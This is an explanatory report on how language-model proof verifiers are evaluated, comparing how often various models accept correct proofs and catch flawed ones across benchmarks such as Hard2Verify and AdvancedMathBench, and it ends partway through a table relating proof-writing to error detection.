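# Error detection as the difference between strong and weak LLM proof verifiers

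## What a proof verifier does and how its mistakes are counted

A proof verifier is a language model that reads a mathematical problem and a proposed proof and judges whether the proof is correct. Most of these proofs also come from language models, which now write solutions to olympiad and research problems in the mix of prose and symbols that mathematicians use. The model that wrote a proof is called its generator. Verifiers are used in both training and research. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generator by rewarding it with the scores that a verifier gave its proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used a verifier to reduce the number of worthless candidates that human experts had to read. When a verifier misses an error, the generator learns to repeat it or an expert wastes time on a flawed proof.

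### Why a proof needs a judge

Many competition math problems end in a number, so a short program can grade them by comparing that number with the answer key. Shao and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't work for proofs. Many problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to compare, and when there is one, a model can reach it through flawed logic or luck.

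Solutions with correct final answers often contain errors, especially on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were right. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those in the hardest of the four problem sets, which was drawn from olympiad-level sources. The solutions came from open models of 2024, which are weak by present standards, but some stronger models have the same problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) compared models that reached similar final-answer accuracy on recent competitions. When a valid proof was also required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

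A formal proof checker such as Lean tests every inference mechanically, so it needs no judgment. But it accepts only proofs written in its own programming language, so somebody has to translate the prose first. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that automatic translation still handled the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary proofs poorly. Human graders can handle the ambiguity, but they are slow. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert labour to mark 200 solutions step by step. These limitations explain the interest in using language models to check proofs.

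### What the verifier receives and returns

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a verifier that receives the problem, the candidate solution and, optionally, a reference solution and a marking scheme. It must find the errors in the reasoning and assign a fair grade. The verifiers discussed below work without a reference solution unless the text says otherwise. Having one may make less difference than one would expect. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight verifiers the official solution, each verifier's accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, and for some it fell.

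Most studies reduce the grade to a yes or a no, but they use different cutoffs. Olympiad graders mark out of seven. Naik and colleagues count only a full seven as correct on the two of their datasets that have such marks. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instructs the model to pass any solution that would earn five or more. If a proof with one easily repaired slip earns six points, a verifier that accepts it is wrong under the first cutoff but right under the second, so any measured error rate depends partly on the marking standard.

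The human labels also contain errors. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%, and even a perfect verifier would disagree with about 5% of such labels.

### Three tasks

Researchers put the question to a verifier in three ways, and Pandit and colleagues tried all of them on the same solutions.

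The most detailed task is to judge each step. A general language model writes "yes" or "no" beside every step. A process reward model is trained to give each step a numerical score instead, and a step counts as rejected if it scores below a cut-off.

In the whole-proof task, the verifier gives one verdict on the entire proof, and a single bad step makes the proof incorrect. A verifier can therefore reach the right verdict without finding the real error. If the error is in step 7 and the verifier objects to a sound step 3, its rejection still counts as correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured how much this raises verifiers' scores. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses short proofs in a simple formal logic, half of them correct. When only the verdict counted, o3 was right 92% of the time and GPT-4o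 51%, which is about chance. When a rejection also had to identify the first error, o3 fell to 82% and GPT-4o to 23%.

In the separate task of finding the first error, the verifier returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench around this task because the steps after an error are hard to label. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does flawless algebra with the 2, it is unclear whether the later steps are correct. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, object to stopping at the first error. Model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip early on and the real failure much later, so a benchmark that records only the first error may reward verifiers for catching trivial slips. Their annotators read to the end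 and record the first fatal error separately from the recoverable ones. This seems better for long proofs, though annotators must decide what counts as fatal.

### The two rates and the two balanced scores

A verifier can go wrong by accepting a flawed proof, which is a false acceptance, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false rejection. Two rates keep these apart:

- True-positive rate (TPR) = correct proofs accepted ÷ all correct proofs
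- True-negative rate (TNR), or error detection rate = flawed proofs rejected ÷ all flawed proofs

The verifier rejects a share 1 − TPR of correct proofs and accepts a share 1 − TNR of flawed ones. The same definitions apply to single steps. In the first-error task, a flawed proof counts as caught only if the verifier identifies the step containing the first error, so a high TNR is harder to achieve.

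Since a pair of numbers is awkward to rank, researchers usually combine them, in one of two ways:

- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2
- Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR)

Balanced accuracy is the arithmetic mean of the two rates, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean. Zheng and colleagues call balanced F1 "F1", which can be confused with the ordinary F1 score of machine learning. Pandit and colleagues point out that the ordinary score uses precision (here, the share of accepted proofs that are correct) instead of the TNR. These scores depend heavily on the task. On the same 200 solutions, GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 89.5% for whole-proof verdicts and 69.7% for finding the first error.

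### One hundred proofs

Suppose a set of 100 proofs has 20 correct and 80 flawed ones. One verifier accepts them all, and another rejects them all. A third checks each proof, accepting 19 of the 20 correct ones and rejecting 40 of the 80 flawed ones.

| Verifier | Right verdicts | Plain accuracy | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
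| Rejects everything | 80 | 80% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads the proofs | 59 | 59% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

By plain accuracy the best of the three is the one that rejects everything, and it would do so without opening the file. The reason lies in how plain accuracy weights the two rates:

Plain accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

Here p is the prevalence, the share of proofs that are correct. When p is 0.2, the TNR has four times the weight of the TPR. If the mixture is reversed to 80 correct and 20 flawed proofs and both verifiers keep the same rates, the third verifier scores 86% and the one that rejects everything drops to 20%. Nie and colleagues raise this objection to accuracy for research mathematics, where valid solutions are rare and a verifier that rejects everything looks accurate.

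Both balanced scores remove the effect of the mixture, but they treat lopsided verifiers differently. Write B for balanced accuracy and d for the gap between TPR and TNR. A little algebra gives

Balanced F1 = B − d² ÷ (4B)

so balanced F1 equals balanced accuracy minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap. The third verifier has B = 0.725 and d = 0.45, and pays about seven points. A verifier with both rates at 72.5% would pay nothing. For a verifier that accepts everything the penalty consumes the whole score, whereas balanced accuracy still awards it 50%.

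Choosing balanced accuracy or balanced F1 can reverse a ranking. On the yes-or-no verdicts that Kong and colleagues collected, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a TPR of 94.0% and a TNR of 49.0%, while GPT-5.2 had 66.9% and 65.0%. Gemini is ahead on balanced accuracy, at 71.5% against about 66%, but GPT-5.2 is ahead on balanced F1, at 65.9% against 64.4%. Which of them is the better verifier depends on how harmful a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection, and neither formula accounts for that.

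Neither score shows the direction of the mistakes, because both formulas are symmetric. A verifier with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 50% gets the same scores as one with the rates swapped, though the first accepts half of all flawed proofs and the second rejects half of all correct ones. A verifier can also have a high TNR simply because it rejects almost everything. On ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of 300 proofs, although 150 of the 300 were correct. It accepted only nine, so its TNR was at least 94% and its TPR at most 6%. A verifier can raise its TNR and lower its TPR just by becoming stricter. This changes its threshold but doesn't improve its discrimination, the ability to tell correct proofs from flawed ones. Any claim about error detection therefore has to include both rates.

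### Swapped labels

Papers on verifiers differ in what they mean by "false positive" and "false negative", because some use "positive" for a correct proof and others use it for a detected error.

Naik and colleagues treat flawed proofs as the positive case, so they call an accepted flawed proof a "false negative". Arkoudas and Batzoglou do the same in their error analysis because they see proof checking as similar to debugging, but in a footnote they use "false-positive rate" for the same mistake. Shao and colleagues and Kong and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false positive. Nie and colleagues likewise use "false negative" for a rejected valid solution, as do Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Variation in Verification*. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "false positive" in a third sense, for a solution with the right final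 answer but flawed reasoning, whether or not a verifier has checked it.

Confusing the two conventions can reverse a finding. Naik and colleagues report that, on average, small models' false negative rates are 13.3 percentage points higher than those of frontier models, while their false positive rates are only 1.1 points higher. They count an accepted flawed proof as a false negative, so this means that small models let more flawed proofs through. A reader used to the other convention would conclude that small models are too harsh. Swapping the labels changes the separate rates but not the balanced scores, which are symmetric.

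From here on, "positive" means "correct", so TPR is the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts and TNR is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. This report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of the ambiguous "false positive" and "false negative", even where a source uses those terms.

### The claim and its rivals

This report examines the claim that error detection separates strong verifiers from weak ones. On this view, nearly all verifiers accept correct proofs, but the weak ones also accept most flawed proofs. Pandit and colleagues make the strong claim that, from their best verifier to their worst, the TNR falls towards zero while the TPR climbs towards 100%. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern in grading. Every model tested gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of sound solutions. The models varied much more on solutions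 with a right answer but invalid reasoning, giving full marks to between 16.6% (Claude Fable 5) and 74.8% (OpenAI's much older o1) of them.

Even if many of these numbers are right, there are three other ways to interpret them. Naik and colleagues argue that small models can already find most of the errors they miss, but that general-purpose prompts don't elicit this ability. Zhou and colleagues found that errors by weak generators are easier to catch than errors by strong ones, which would mean that the TNR depends partly on the proofs being checked. A verifier can also fail by being too harsh. Kong and colleagues consider catching errors the main bottleneck, but they also found that GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all of them over minor or conventional omissions, which suggests that false rejections deserve equal weight.

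## The case that weak verifiers fail by missing errors

The best evidence for the claim comes from Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the language-processing conference ACL the following July. It reports each verifier's TPR and TNR on all three verification tasks. The absolute rates are dated because newer models have overtaken the generators and verifiers, most of which are from 2025, but the way the two rates vary from model to model is still informative.

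### Two hundred proofs, marked step by step

The 80 problems come from ten recent competitions. Nearly half were candidate problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and twelve are from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a solution to every problem in numbered steps, without web search or code. Pandit and colleagues discarded degenerate outputs and solutions that packed the argument into a few dense steps, leaving 200 solutions. They planted no errors, so the models made every mistake while trying to solve the problems.

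Fifty-two annotators graded the solutions with the official answers beside them. Grading took about 90 minutes per solution, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 incorrect. They marked a step incorrect if it made an unsupported leap or cited a theorem without meeting its conditions, and they had instructions to record any error, "no matter how minor". A step that built on an earlier error also counted as incorrect, even if its own reasoning was sound. Because a missing case has no step to mark, annotators marked the step that stated the incomplete result, or the last step if the proof as a whole left out the case.

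Pandit and colleagues then tested 23 general language models and six process reward models as verifiers. The prompt for the language models included the rule about building on an earlier error.

### The rates by step

Across the 23 language models, the TPR for single steps runs from 84.4% to 98.4% and the TNR from 10.1% to 78.7%. The standard deviation is 3.6 points for the TPR and 19.7 points for the TNR. Here are seven of the models, with the rates also converted into numbers of steps:

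| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Correct steps rejected (of 1,080) | Flawed steps accepted (of 780) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.35% | 78.72% | 61 | 166 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15% | 78.59% | 128 | 167 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.54% | 61.67% | 59 | 299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50% | 43.72% | 27 | 439 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.24% | 14.10% | 19 | 670 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.43% | 10.13% | 17 | 701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.44% | 13.21% | 168 | 677 |

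Replacing GPT-5 with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that does respectably on the easier ProcessBench, would avoid 44 false rejections but add 535 false acceptances. Llama accepts 98% of correct steps and 90% of flawed ones, so its approval is very weak evidence that a step is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 falls between GPT-5 and Llama, accepting a few more correct steps than GPT-5 but also more than half of the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-7B is worse than Llama because it accepts a larger share of flawed steps than of correct ones.

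### Two gaps that a verifier accepted

Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B to see what kind of error it misses. This open model accepts 97% of correct steps and rejects 37% of flawed ones. They describe two examples, both from IMO shortlist problems.

In a solution to a 2023 problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that two polynomials can be equal at one point and have different coefficients. For instance, x² and 2x − 1 both equal 1 at x = 1. Seed-OSS accepted the step without mentioning the generalization.

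In a solution to a 2024 problem, Claude Sonnet 4 began a proof by cases but treated only one case. It wrote α, a number that is not an even integer, as m + β with m odd and 2/3 ≤ β < 1, and ignored the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. The step also used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, by which the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The annotators wanted the proof to specify which estimate it took from the theorem and which n it chose. Seed-OSS also accepted this step.

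Both flawed steps leave out something the argument needs. A verifier that only checks whether each written line looks plausible will miss the gap, because finding it requires working out what a complete argument would need. This could explain how a model can comment fluently on every step and still accept nearly all of them. But these are two examples from one verifier. Pandit and colleagues call the problem recurrent but don't say how many of the 780 flawed steps are of this kind.

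### Must a verifier be able to solve the problem?

Pandit and colleagues noticed that the models they tested rank in roughly the same order at verifying proofs as at solving hard mathematics. They cautiously suggest that checking proofs may require some baseline ability to solve problems. But they don't give a figure for the correlation, and the models rank similarly on other traits. Six of the seven models with the lowest TNRs, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, answer without reasoning at length first, which might account for much of the drop. Size made little difference among the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which all have TNRs between 36% and 38%.

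Another of their analyses seems to conflict with this. Each generator checked its own solutions, and on most problems it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator. But the verifier can easily come out ahead in this comparison, because the share of steps judged correctly is plain accuracy. A verifier that accepts everything is right about every correct step, so it ties with the generator without checking anything. To score higher, it only has to catch a few errors without rejecting many correct steps. When half the steps are correct, a verifier with Claude Sonnet 4's overall rates judges 71% of all steps correctly and still accepts most of the flawed ones. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether checking is easier than solving, and it is compatible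 with the idea of a precondition.

### Does the ranking create the pattern?

Pandit and colleagues make their case with a chart of the two rates in which the models appear in order of balanced F1. That order guarantees part of the result. Balanced F1 responds more strongly to whichever rate is lower, and differentiating its formula shows by how much:

Effect of one point of TNR ÷ effect of one point of TPR = (TPR ÷ TNR)²

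The ratio is 1.4 for GPT-5, 5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 94 for Llama-3.3-70B. Because 20 of the 23 models have a TPR above 90%, sorting by balanced F1 is almost the same as sorting by TNR. The TNR in a chart sorted this way has to fall from left to right, so the downward slope is not evidence of anything.

The highest and lowest values of a rate don't depend on how anyone sorts the models. Comparisons between models from one company also show the pattern without any ranking. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini accept nearly the same share of correct steps (their TPRs are within half a point of each other), but they reject 78.7% and 67.3% of flawed steps (TNR), respectively. The older GPT-4.1 has a TPR four points higher than GPT-5's and a TNR 65 points lower.

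On this benchmark, most of a weak verifier's mistakes are flawed steps that it accepts. One could also object that a TPR near 100% has little room to vary, and compare error rates as ratios instead. By that measure, the share of correct steps rejected varies more across verifiers, by a factor of ten (from 1.6% to 15.6%) compared with about four for the share of flawed steps accepted. But the number of correct steps rejected ranges only from 17 to 168, while the number of flawed steps accepted ranges from 166 to 701.

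These data give less support to the other half of the claim, that the TPR rises as the TNR falls. The correlation between the two rates across the 23 models is only about −0.15. GPT-4.1 and Llama fit the description, but the two smaller Qwen2.5 models reject more correct steps than most models and still miss most errors.

### Three detection rates for one verifier

GPT-5 has a true negative rate of 79% for single steps, 94% for whole proofs and 63% for locating the first error. The rates differ because each task counts different things.

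The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error. Those solutions have 780 incorrect steps, about five each, and many of these steps follow from an earlier mistake. Suppose step 3 of a nine-step proof is wrong and every later step depends on it, so that seven steps count as incorrect. A verifier that misses the mistake and finds the later reasoning sound makes seven false acceptances through one oversight. If it catches the mistake but judges the later steps on their own merits, it rejects only one of the seven, even though it has found the only real error. The TNR for steps therefore gives extra weight to mistakes that many later steps depend on, and it also measures how faithfully a verifier applies the rule that a step depending on an earlier error is incorrect.

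Whole-proof verdicts remove this repetition, because a verifier needs to object to only one of the five or so flawed steps to reject a proof. The gap between strong and weak verifiers widens here, with TNRs ranging from 16.5% for Llama to 93.7% for GPT-5, which rejects 148 of the 158 flawed proofs. If repeated errors had created the gap, it would have shrunk.

The same rule lowers the TPR, because one false rejection is enough to reject a correct proof. GPT-5 accepts 94% of correct steps but 86% of correct proofs. If its false rejections were scattered at random, it would accept fewer than 60% of correct proofs, since each proof has about nine steps. The false rejections must therefore cluster in the same proofs or fall mainly in proofs that contain a real error elsewhere.

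GPT-5 located the first error in only 99 of the 158 flawed proofs. This task had its own prompt, whose wording could partly explain the low figure, so Pandit and colleagues also derived the first error from the "yes" and "no" verdicts. Their figures imply that GPT-5 then located 107 first errors and rejected another 41 flawed proofs at the wrong place.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, distinguish these two ways of failing. A verifier may accept every step, or it may reject the proof but name the wrong step. For the step-by-step verdicts on Hard2Verify, the published rates imply the following split of the 158 flawed proofs:

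| Verifier | Accepted the proof | Rejected it, wrong first error | Rejected it, right first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 41 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 62 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 55 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 126 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 132 | 20 | 6 |

When GPT-5 rejects a flawed proof, it correctly identifies the first error 72% of the time, compared with 41% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 23% for Llama. The weaker verifiers reject fewer flawed proofs and locate the first error in a smaller share of those they reject, so whole-proof TNRs probably overstate their ability to detect errors. But location is an imperfect test, as Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which uses the same benchmark and treats location as a proxy for identifying the true error. A verifier can name the right step for a bad reason,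 or raise a valid objection to the step after the error.

### How uniform is the TPR?

The claim also requires that verifiers accept correct proofs at similar rates. The evidence for this is fairly strong for single steps, where each model judged 1,080 correct ones. For whole proofs, the TPR is based on only 42 correct proofs (a count again inferred from the percentages), so one verdict changes it by 2.4 points. GPT-5 accepted 36 of them and Llama accepted 41. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 72% to 93% for GPT-5 and about 88% to nearly 100% for Llama, so the sample is too small to show whether GPT-5 is harsher on correct proofs.

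Pandit and colleagues report the same trend in all three tasks, but the ranges for the 23 language models differ considerably:

| Task | Range of TPR | Range of TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each step | 84.4% to 98.4% | 10.1% to 78.7% |
| Judge the whole proof | 66.7% to 97.6% | 16.5% to 93.7% |
| Find the first error | 42.9% to 97.6% | 1.3% to 62.7% |

In the first-error task, the TPR varies almost as much as the TNR, and some strong models have low TPRs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 34 of the 42 correct proofs when it judged every step, but only 22 when asked to find the first incorrect step. A prompt that implies there is an error may lead some models to report one. Verifiers therefore accept correct proofs at similar rates only under some prompts. The lowest-ranked models still detect errors poorly in this task, with Llama locating 2 of 158 first errors.

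A rerun by Zhou and colleagues supports both points. They gave the first-error task on Hard2Verify to five small or older models, which had TNRs of 4% to 19% and TPRs of 69% to 94%. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 69% of the correct proofs in their run and 43% in the original one, but its TNR was 10% in both.

### Tests on other proofs and newer models

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) explicitly conclude from whole-proof verdicts on three datasets that the TPR is almost the same for strong and weak models, while the TNR varies a lot. This is less independent support than it seems, because only one of the datasets, a set of graded solutions to IMO-level problems, adds new human judgments. Of the other two, one is Hard2Verify, and GPT-5 labeled the other, a set of university-level problems.

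They also re-read cases from that dataset in which a verifier had rejected a proof that the graders considered correct. The verifier ran several checks on each proof and rejected it if any check reported a flaw. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, nine to minor ones, and two were baseless. Of 20 by the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless. Verifiers with similar TPRs can therefore differ in quality, because some of a strong verifier's false rejections are really mistakes in the labels. Hard2Verify had more rounds of review, so it may have fewer such mistakes.

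*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the step-level task on Hard2Verify with 13 models, twelve of which were not in the original test. In the terms used here, the results give TPRs from 85% to 98% and TNRs from 34% to 83%. The lowest TNR has risen since 2025, but TNR still varies far more than TPR. The paper also calculated confidence intervals, resampling whole solutions to account for one mistake recurring across steps. The intervals for balanced F1 extend about three to seven points either side. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9% and the weakest model, MiniMax-M3, scored 50.4%, so chance in the choice of proofs can't explain the gap.

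Unlike the original prompt, theirs required the model to support each objection with specific evidence from the step and to discard vague ones, which probably suppresses some valid rejections. Under this prompt, gpt-oss-120B rejected 50% of flawed steps, compared with 62% in the original test. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 reached a balanced F1 of 85.3%, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8%.

The newer results also give more support to the idea that the TPR rises as the TNR falls, with a correlation of about −0.85 across the 13 models. GPT-5.4 has the highest TNR and the lowest TPR, while Google's small open model Gemma 4 31B accepts 98% of correct steps but misses about two thirds of the flawed ones. The difference between these models may therefore be at least partly one of strictness. Strictness can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.4 also has a much higher balanced accuracy than Gemma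 (83.9% against 66.3%).

### The exception of process reward models

A weak verifier need not be lenient, as the six process reward models in Hard2Verify show. Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 52% of correct steps and 75% of flawed ones, which is worse than guessing on this benchmark. On whole proofs it is extremely harsh, with percentages that correspond to rejecting 70 of 73 flawed proofs and accepting three of 17 correct ones. Its TNR of 95.9% is higher than GPT-5's, yet it located the first error in just four of the 73 flawed proofs.

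This happens because a proof is rejected if any one of its steps is rejected. A model that rejects about half of all correct steps will reject almost any proof with several steps, whether or not it has detected an error. The other process reward models have the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of them on whole proofs, accepts 90% of correct steps but only 56% of correct proofs. Pandit and colleagues also point out that such models estimate whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is valid.

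These figures are less reliable than those for the language models. Pandit and colleagues chose each model's cut-off by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 solutions from the benchmark, and found that the choice could change performance considerably. The percentages are also consistent with only 90 to 100 proofs per model, 17 or 18 of them correct, so a single verdict on a correct proof would change the whole-proof TPR by almost six points.

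## Graduate-level proofs and the link between writing proofs and catching errors

Hard2Verify has only 42 correct proofs, too few to show whether strong verifiers are harsher on correct work than weak ones. AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues released in July 2026, has about ten times as many, and its problems come from university mathematics instead of competitions. One part, ProverBench, has 245 problems for models to prove, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The other, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs for models to check. The published error counts imply that roughly half of these proofs are correct.

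### Choosing and marking the proofs

Experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. An error is fatal if it breaks the argument as a whole, and recoverable if a small correction would repair it. One proof in the set is meant to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, which makes it a circle, and concludes in step 9 that the circle is the shortest. The expert marked step 9 as fatal because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since any other positive whole number is smaller than its square and so can't be the largest. Step 5 has a recoverable error, a sign convention that doesn't match the proof's definition of the normal vector.

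A proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error. Accepting a sound argument with a notation slip is therefore a false acceptance, although the annotation guidelines say that a recoverable error need not invalidate a proof. The more such proofs there are, the more the TNR understates a lenient verifier's ability to find serious errors. The difference between a correct proof and a flawed one can also be small. A "small omitted justification" makes a proof flawed, but omitting a step that mathematicians conventionally skip does not, and nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections come from treating the second kind of omission as the first.

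Kong and colleagues kept only proofs that one open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, was unsure about. Clean proofs and glaring errors are therefore probably scarce, and most verifiers would score higher on an ordinary sample. But the selection also removed flawed proofs that Intern-S2 confidently accepted, which might have fooled other models too. It could also affect the ranking, because models similar to Intern-S2 will find more of these proofs borderline than models with different strengths. Intern-S2 still did better than chance in the final test, where it rejected only 17 correct proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, for a TPR of about 96% and a TNR of about 40%.

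The annotators could also read several model-written assessments of each proof, but were told not to trust them by default. They may have been more likely to miss errors that no model had noticed, which would make the verifiers look better than they are.

### Both rates vary

These are the rates for plain accept-or-reject verdicts, with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh"):

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
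|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% |

The TNR again varies widely, by 35 points among these six models. But the TPR also varies by almost 30 points, so the verifiers here accept correct proofs at different rates. Gemini's TPR is 15 points higher than GPT-5.5's, which has a margin of error of roughly four points with about 450 correct proofs. On this benchmark, the two verifiers that catch the most errors clearly reject more correct proofs than the lenient ones do.

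Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 would prevent 35 false acceptances for every 100 flawed proofs and add between 17 and 18 false rejections for every 100 correct ones. The switch is worthwhile when most of the proofs are flawed but doubtful when most are correct. Strictness doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.2 has both a lower TPR and a lower TNR, which makes it the worse verifier.

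### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verdict can be right for the wrong reason, so Kong and colleagues score the verdicts a second time. They use a language model to compare the verifier's objections with the experts' annotations. A rejection earns full credit if the verifier finds the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, without adding substantial objections of its own. It earns 0.75 if the verifier finds the fatal error but misses some of the recoverable ones or raises a few minor unfounded objections. It earns 0.5 if the verifier's reasons are a poor match for the experts'. Accepting a flawed proof earns nothing.

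Under this scoring, the average TNR falls by 12.3 points, and the best model reaches only 55.8%. TNR is now an average of credits rather than a share of proofs, and the scoring is fairly generous, since a verifier that rejected every flawed proof for baseless reasons would score 50%. The fall gives a rough estimate of how often the average verifier rejected a flawed proof with objections that did not fully match the experts'. This happened for about 25% of the flawed proofs if each such rejection lost half a credit, or about 49% if each lost a quarter.

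Some of those objections may have been valid. The scoring instructions treat the experts' annotations as final, so a verifier that finds a real error the experts missed gets no credit and may lose some. Huang and colleagues found such cases among GPT-5's apparent false rejections on another dataset.

*FaithSieve* (2026) found a loss of similar size. Experts marked the first faulty step in proofs that GPT-4o had written. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 87.0% of university-level proofs, but only 75.0% when it also had to identify the faulty step. On olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory, its score fell from 88.3% to 72.3%. Only flawed proofs have a faulty step to find, so the loss among them must be larger than these 12 and 16 points.

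### The errors that get through

Pandit and colleagues had two examples of a verifier that overlooked a gap in an argument, but no count. Kong and colleagues classified every flawed proof that GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2 accepted:

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 (46%) | 100 (40%) |
| Incomplete argument | 14 (13%) | 45 (18%) |
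| Slip in a computation | 15 (13%) | 32 (13%) |
| Misreading of the problem | 11 (10%) | 33 (13%) |
| Other kinds | 21 (19%) | 41 (16%) |
| All accepted flawed proofs | 112 | 251 |

Logical leaps and incomplete arguments account for 58% of both verifiers' misses. The weaker verifier misses more than twice as many errors, but in much the same proportions, so it seems to miss more errors of every kind.

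Kong and colleagues infer that verifiers struggle to detect errors that require looking at the whole argument. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't show it. If leaps and gaps also make up 58% of all the errors in the set, they are no harder for verifiers to detect than other errors. Settling this would require the detection rate for each kind of error.

An example from October 2026 shows that LLM verifiers can miss even a crude gap. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labelled model-written proofs with help from the proof checker Lean. One proof was supposed to show that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different points. It derives an inequality, introduces the letter S for the sum of some coefficients, and stops at step 19 without producing either point. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) accepted all nineteen steps. The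 task may have contributed, because it required a label for each step and each step may be sound by itself, but the models also had to give a verdict on the proof.

### Do better writers make better checkers?

Pandit and colleagues noticed that the models that solve hard problems well also tend to verify well, but gave no correlation. Kong and colleagues measured one. Their two sets share 31 doctoral-level problems, so each model could write proofs for the same problems on which it had checked other proofs, 91 of them in all. An automatic verifier, which they had trained on expert annotations, graded the new proofs. The test covered ten models, one of them at two reasoning settings. The TNR here uses the second scoring, with credit for the reasons:

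| Model | Proofs written correctly | TPR | TNR (second scoring) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.5-high | 59.7% | 52.6% | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5% |
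| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.4% | 80.4% | 49.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.8% | 92.4% | 44.5% | 60.1% |
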